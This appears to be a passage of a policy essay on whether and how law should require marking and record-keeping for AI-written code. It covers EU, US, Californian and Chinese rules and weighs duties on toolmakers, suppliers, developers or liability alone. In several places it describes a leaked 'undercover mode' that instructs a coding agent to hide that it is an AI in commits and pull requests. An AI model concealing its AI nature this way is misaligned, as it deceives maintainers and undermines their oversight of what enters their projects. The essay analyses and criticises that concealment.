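Coding agents fall under the first paragraph of Article 50, which requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission lists coding agents among its examples and excludes code completion. An agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A hidden machine-readable mark is not enough on its own, because the person has to be able to notice the disclosure.

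If an agent opens a pull request from its own account and answers the maintainer's questions, it has to identify itself and the person it works for. If Dana submits the agent's code and answers the questions herself, the duty doesn't apply, because the maintainer is dealing with her. The duty may still apply if she just passes along the agent's replies, because the Commission exempts AI replies only when a person has properly reviewed and sent them. A maintainer would find it hard to tell whether she had properly reviewed them.

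Providers must also design their systems to disclose that they are AI whenever someone asks. A feature like Anthropic's undercover mode would be hard to reconcile with this rule if the agent itself were talking to maintainers. Limiting the feature to a company's own staff would not necessarily exempt it, because a company that develops an interactive system for its own use also counts as a provider. But Anthropic's feature was in use before August, and its known instructions concerned commits and pull requests that employees submitted, so there is no good basis for saying that Anthropic broke this law.

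Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. Toolmakers have had to tell people when they are interacting with an AI since 2 August. Tools already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output as AI-generated, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, so national authorities have had only a few days to enforce the marking duty against those tools.

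### Reviewed text and reviewed code

The fourth paragraph of Article 50 requires people and organisations that use AI to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

This resembles the argument that AI-written code needs no marker because a developer reviewed it and is accountable for it, but the Commission's conditions for the exemption are stricter than much code review.

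| Condition for published text | Equivalent for Dana's code |
|---|---|
| Someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance | A developer who understands billing reads the change, beyond its formatting |
| The reviewer at least checks the facts | The reviewer checks what the code does, including for refunds |
| Automated review and cursory approval don't count | Passing tests, or approval by an AI reviewer, is not enough |
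| A substantive AI change after approval ends the exemption | If the agent edits the code again, someone must review it again |
| The public can find out who is responsible | The sign-off names a person whom users can contact |

Many teams could adopt these conditions as a definition of real review. Dana's glance at the agent's fix would fail the first two.

Copying the exemption would be a mistake if the purpose of disclosure is to trace failures. A reader of a news article mainly needs to know that someone checked it, and the exemption provides for that. Knowing who had reviewed Dana's function was not enough for Ben. An exemption for reviewed code would also cover nearly all code that companies release, because most companies can point to an approval. A regulator would then have to judge whether each review had been thorough, which is as hard to establish afterwards as who wrote the code.

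### Copyright registration in the United States

American law already requires people to disclose AI-written code in one situation, when they register a program for copyright. Registration is voluntary, but owners of American works generally need it before they can sue for infringement.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) reports that some people applying to register works had named an AI system as author or co-author. Others had left AI out of the application but mentioned a tool in the work's title or acknowledgments. The Office responded by requiring applicants to disclose AI-generated content and briefly explain what the human author contributed. It also told them, much as journal editors tell authors, not to list an AI tool as an author merely because they had used it.

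The disclosure can be very short. An applicant may exclude "source code generated by artificial intelligence" from the claim without saying which lines that covers, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky*. In a webinar, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, staff promised never to demand a detailed list of every use of AI. Applicants need to disclose an AI-generated part only if it would be creative enough for copyright on its own. Dana could probably leave out her rounding function, since it is short and its purpose dictates most of it, but she would have to disclose a large module that the agent had designed and written.

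This threshold suits copyright but not the tracing of faults, because a function with no creative content can still be wrong.

### Who owns AI-written code

The Copyright Office requires disclosure because American copyright protects only what people create. The Office's January 2025 report confirmed that position but made the extent of protection depend on the facts of each case, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Issues Report on Copyrightability of Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material*. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled in 2025 that copyright requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had brought that case after trying to register an image that he said a machine had made on its own. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Ham, a legal blogger.

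Thaler's case settles little for a developer who guides an agent with dozens of prompts and corrections. The Copyright Office does not protect AI-generated material if a person had too little control over it, as National Law Review explains, but a court would have to decide how much control is enough for a particular program.

If an agent drafted forty lines and Dana rewrote fifteen, her employer can expect to own the copyright in the creative parts of her fifteen, and perhaps in how she selected and arranged the rest. If she typed a one-sentence prompt and accepted the result, there may be no copyright in the function. Her employment contract wouldn't change this because, as Ham points out, a work without a human author has no copyright to assign.

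The company could still protect the code as a trade secret or through contracts with its customers. But if the code became public, a competitor could probably copy the AI-written parts without infringing copyright. Open-source projects have a related problem, because their licences rely on copyright. A project that requires users to share their modifications might be unable to enforce that requirement against someone who copied only files an agent had written.

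Companies that want to own their code therefore have a reason to record how they made it, even if no regulator requires them to. Useful evidence includes prompts, rejected designs, manual edits and anything else that shows what a person contributed, and most of it is in the session record. National Law Review advises businesses to document enough human-authored expression to support ownership and enforcement.

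The same rules also give owners a reason to disclose too little, since the less AI they admit to using, the more they appear to own. The Office can't check this from the code. But an applicant who hides AI-generated material risks losing the registration, according to the law firm Finnegan, and the risk is greatest in a lawsuit, when the opponent can demand the session records and has good reason to read them. A regulator could learn from this arrangement, in which the government inspects very little and owners are deterred from making false statements by opponents who would gain from exposing them. However, this deters only owners who expect to sue, and it doesn't affect code that nobody registers.

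### Labelling laws in California and China

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024, which legislators postponed to August 2026, applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must offer a free detection tool and put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio. The Act doesn't cover text, so it doesn't cover AI-written code. Its licensing rule would still be a useful model. A company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the system's ability to add the hidden disclosures. A similar rule for code would stop a company that builds a product on someone else's coding agent from removing the feature that marks code as AI-written.

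China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover text but don't mention source code. They require visible labels on content that might mislead the public and hidden labels in file metadata. The visible labels are meant for services such as chatbots and writing tools, so they probably don't apply to a function in a repository. The hidden label requirement could still apply, although a plain source file has no separate place for metadata.

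Two of the Chinese rules deal with removal. A provider may leave off the visible label if the user asks, but it must keep a log for at least six months and tell the user that they are now responsible for labeling. The measures also forbid people to maliciously delete or hide labels, or to supply tools for doing so. Applied to code, the first rule would let Dana turn off a trailer while leaving a record for investigators. The ban on tools would be riskier to copy, because `git commit --amend` can remove a trailer and developers use it every day for other purposes. The word "maliciously" is meant to protect them, but someone would have to prove the motive.

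### Questions from government buyers

Public buyers have begun asking suppliers about AI, usually in general terms. In 2024 the British government published optional questions on whether a bidder had used AI to write its tender or would use it to deliver the service. The answers don't affect the bid's score. A 2025 White House memorandum on buying AI told agencies to consider whether a contract should require the supplier to disclose its use of AI.

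A software company could truthfully answer both with "yes, our developers use coding assistants", and nearly every company could now say the same. Neither requires the supplier to record which code an agent wrote or to keep the logs. Agencies that want this information would have to require it in their own contracts.

### Four options for a regulator

None of these rules clearly requires anyone to mark AI-written code or keep a record of how it was made. A regulator who wanted to require either would have to decide who must comply, since each group controls different information.

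| Who bears the duty | Benefit | Cost | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmakers | Most agent-written code gets a marker without effort by developers | Building the features; privacy risks from longer storage | Test the tools, then fine the maker |
| Suppliers to government or critical infrastructure | Records exist where a failure would do most harm | Record-keeping, audits, legal review | Contract terms, inspections, penalties for false statements |
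| Individual developers | In principle covers every use of AI | Legal risk for millions of people, including volunteers | No reliable method |
| Nobody, beyond liability for defects | No new paperwork | Victims must bring a case; little learning across projects | Courts |

The options can be combined, and a duty on toolmakers would make a duty on suppliers much cheaper to meet.

### A duty on toolmakers

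A handful of companies make the most widely used coding agents, so a regulator could reach a large share of AI-written code by regulating those companies. It could require their agents to have a marker that is on by default, a session record that lasts, and no built-in mode that instructs a model to hide that it is an AI.

The default marker is the easiest part to enforce. An inspector can install the tool, ask it to fix a bug and read the commit. The rule has to let users turn the marker off, because Kubernetes forbids AI trailers and other projects want their own format. It also has to require accurate markers, because a law that punished only missing ones would encourage toolmakers to mark every commit. False markers like those VS Code's users complained about would then become more common.

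The duty would still be useful if users could turn the marker off. Many markers are missing because nobody in the project thought about the setting, and turning the marker on by default would fix that. Even if some users opted out, a large rise in the share of marked code would make estimates of AI-caused flaws much more reliable.

Session records need more care, because requiring vendors to store every prompt for years would create an archive of other companies' secrets. A better rule would have the tool save the record where the customer chooses and ask before deleting anything, so that each customer decides how long to keep its transcripts. Toolmakers would have to add an export function and a setting, and customers would pay for the storage.

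The ban on concealment would be the hardest part to enforce, since the instructions to conceal are inside the product. Outsiders learned of undercover mode only through a leak. An inspector could run the tool in a public test project and check whether its messages disclose AI involvement, but the inspector's version might not include a mode meant for staff. Access to the vendor's internal instructions and protection for employees who report a hidden mode would help more than testing.

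Confidentiality is not a good reason to reject the ban, because a generic label keeps a model's codename secret. The EU's code of practice takes a similar approach to the content it does cover. According to IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, the code encourages signatories to record more than the minimum but to leave out private and business-sensitive information.

The most serious objection is that anyone determined to avoid the duty could do so. A user can copy an open-source agent and delete the lines that add a marker. Article 50 applies to AI systems released under open-source licences, but a regulator would struggle to find whoever had published a modified copy. A user can also instruct an ordinary agent not to mention AI. The duty would therefore improve the records of people who don't mind disclosing, but would catch few people who want to avoid it. Those records would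 be enough to trace most faults, but they would do very little for a maintainer who wants to keep AI-written code out of a project.

### A duty on suppliers

A government can require more of the companies it buys from, and of those whose software runs hospitals, power grids or payment systems. It could require them to keep a signed attestation for each change and the session record for a fixed period, and to give both to an investigator after a serious failure.

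The supplier would not have to hand over prompts when it delivers the software. This answers most of the confidentiality objection, because the buyer would hold only a short statement for each release, and the sensitive material would stay with the supplier unless something went wrong. Government buyers would also have fewer secrets to protect.

The burden would depend on the supplier's size. A supplier that already uses managed tools could meet the duty with a setting, some storage and a quarterly audit like the one at Dana's company. A firm of five people, with no audit team, would find it much harder. A regulator could exempt small firms unless their software is critical, as long as large contractors did not pass the whole duty down to them.

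Open-source components are a bigger difficulty. Dana's billing program uses a PDF library that volunteers maintain, and perhaps neither she nor they know which parts an agent wrote. If the law required an answer, suppliers would press volunteers for paperwork they have no duty to provide, or replace their libraries with unpublished code. Suppliers should therefore have to disclose AI use only in code that they or their contractors wrote, and be allowed to answer "unknown" for the rest. That leaves a large gap, because open-source components may make up most of the program.

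Enforcement would rely on contracts, inspections and penalties for false statements. In the United States, a company that knowingly makes a false claim to get paid by the government can owe three times the government's loss. An inspector could choose a few code changes at random, ask for the session records and compare them with the attestations. The federal security attestations lacked a check like this. However, the records won't show code that a developer pasted in from a personal chatbot account.

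A supplier might reasonably object that honest bidders would lose contracts. If one bidder reports that agents wrote 60% of its code and another reports 10%, a cautious official may prefer the second, even though its developers may just have recorded their use of agents less carefully. The British approach of not scoring the answers reduces this risk. Requiring the records but not asking for the percentage until after the award would be safer still.

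### A duty on individual developers

A law could instead require everyone who publishes or delivers AI-written code to disclose that AI wrote it. Only this option would in principle cover a developer who copies a function from a chatbot, and it would treat volunteers and large companies alike.

A legal requirement to disclose AI-written code would also be almost impossible to enforce. Detectors are too unreliable to prove a violation, and a regulator has no access to the logs that an employer can check, so it would mostly learn of violations from the people who admitted them.

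The burden of mandatory disclosure would fall on conscientious people. Volunteers would have to learn what counts as AI-written and risk a fine for a mistake that would otherwise bring only a polite reminder from the maintainers. People who hide their AI use would risk very little. Some volunteers would stop contributing, and maintainers would know no more than before about the code they still received.

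The duties that Article 50 of the EU AI Act places on people who use AI do not apply to personal, non-professional activity. Employees who follow their company's instructions do not have separate duties either, because the company bears them. A regulator of AI-written code would have good reason to do the same and leave individuals to the rules of their employer or project.

### Liability without a disclosure duty

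The remaining option is to make companies pay for the harm their software does and let them decide what to record. The law would not have to define AI-written code or keep up with new tools, and companies would have the same reason to test a function whether a person or an AI wrote it. This would write into law the view that people are responsible for their code whatever tool they used.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will strengthen that responsibility for products sold after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. People who are injured, or whose property or data is damaged, don't have to show how the defect arose. Open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, which protects volunteers. Business customers who lose money, like those whose refunds were a cent short, would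 have to rely on their contracts.

Liability gives companies mixed reasons to keep records. A court can order a manufacturer to produce evidence and may presume that the product was defective if it refuses. But the duty covers only evidence the manufacturer has, so a company that let its session logs expire on schedule has no logs to produce, and its lawyers may prefer that. A log could help the company in a contract dispute if it shows careful prompting and thorough review, but not if it shows Dana glancing at the fix and committing it. So liability alone may lead cautious companies to record less.

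Courts also look at one product at a time. If Ben's company compensated its customers and fixed the rounding function, the case would be over, and nobody would have a reason to tell other users of model-4.1 to check their refunds. The flaw would eventually cost the makers of other affected products money too, but each would learn about it from its own injured customers.
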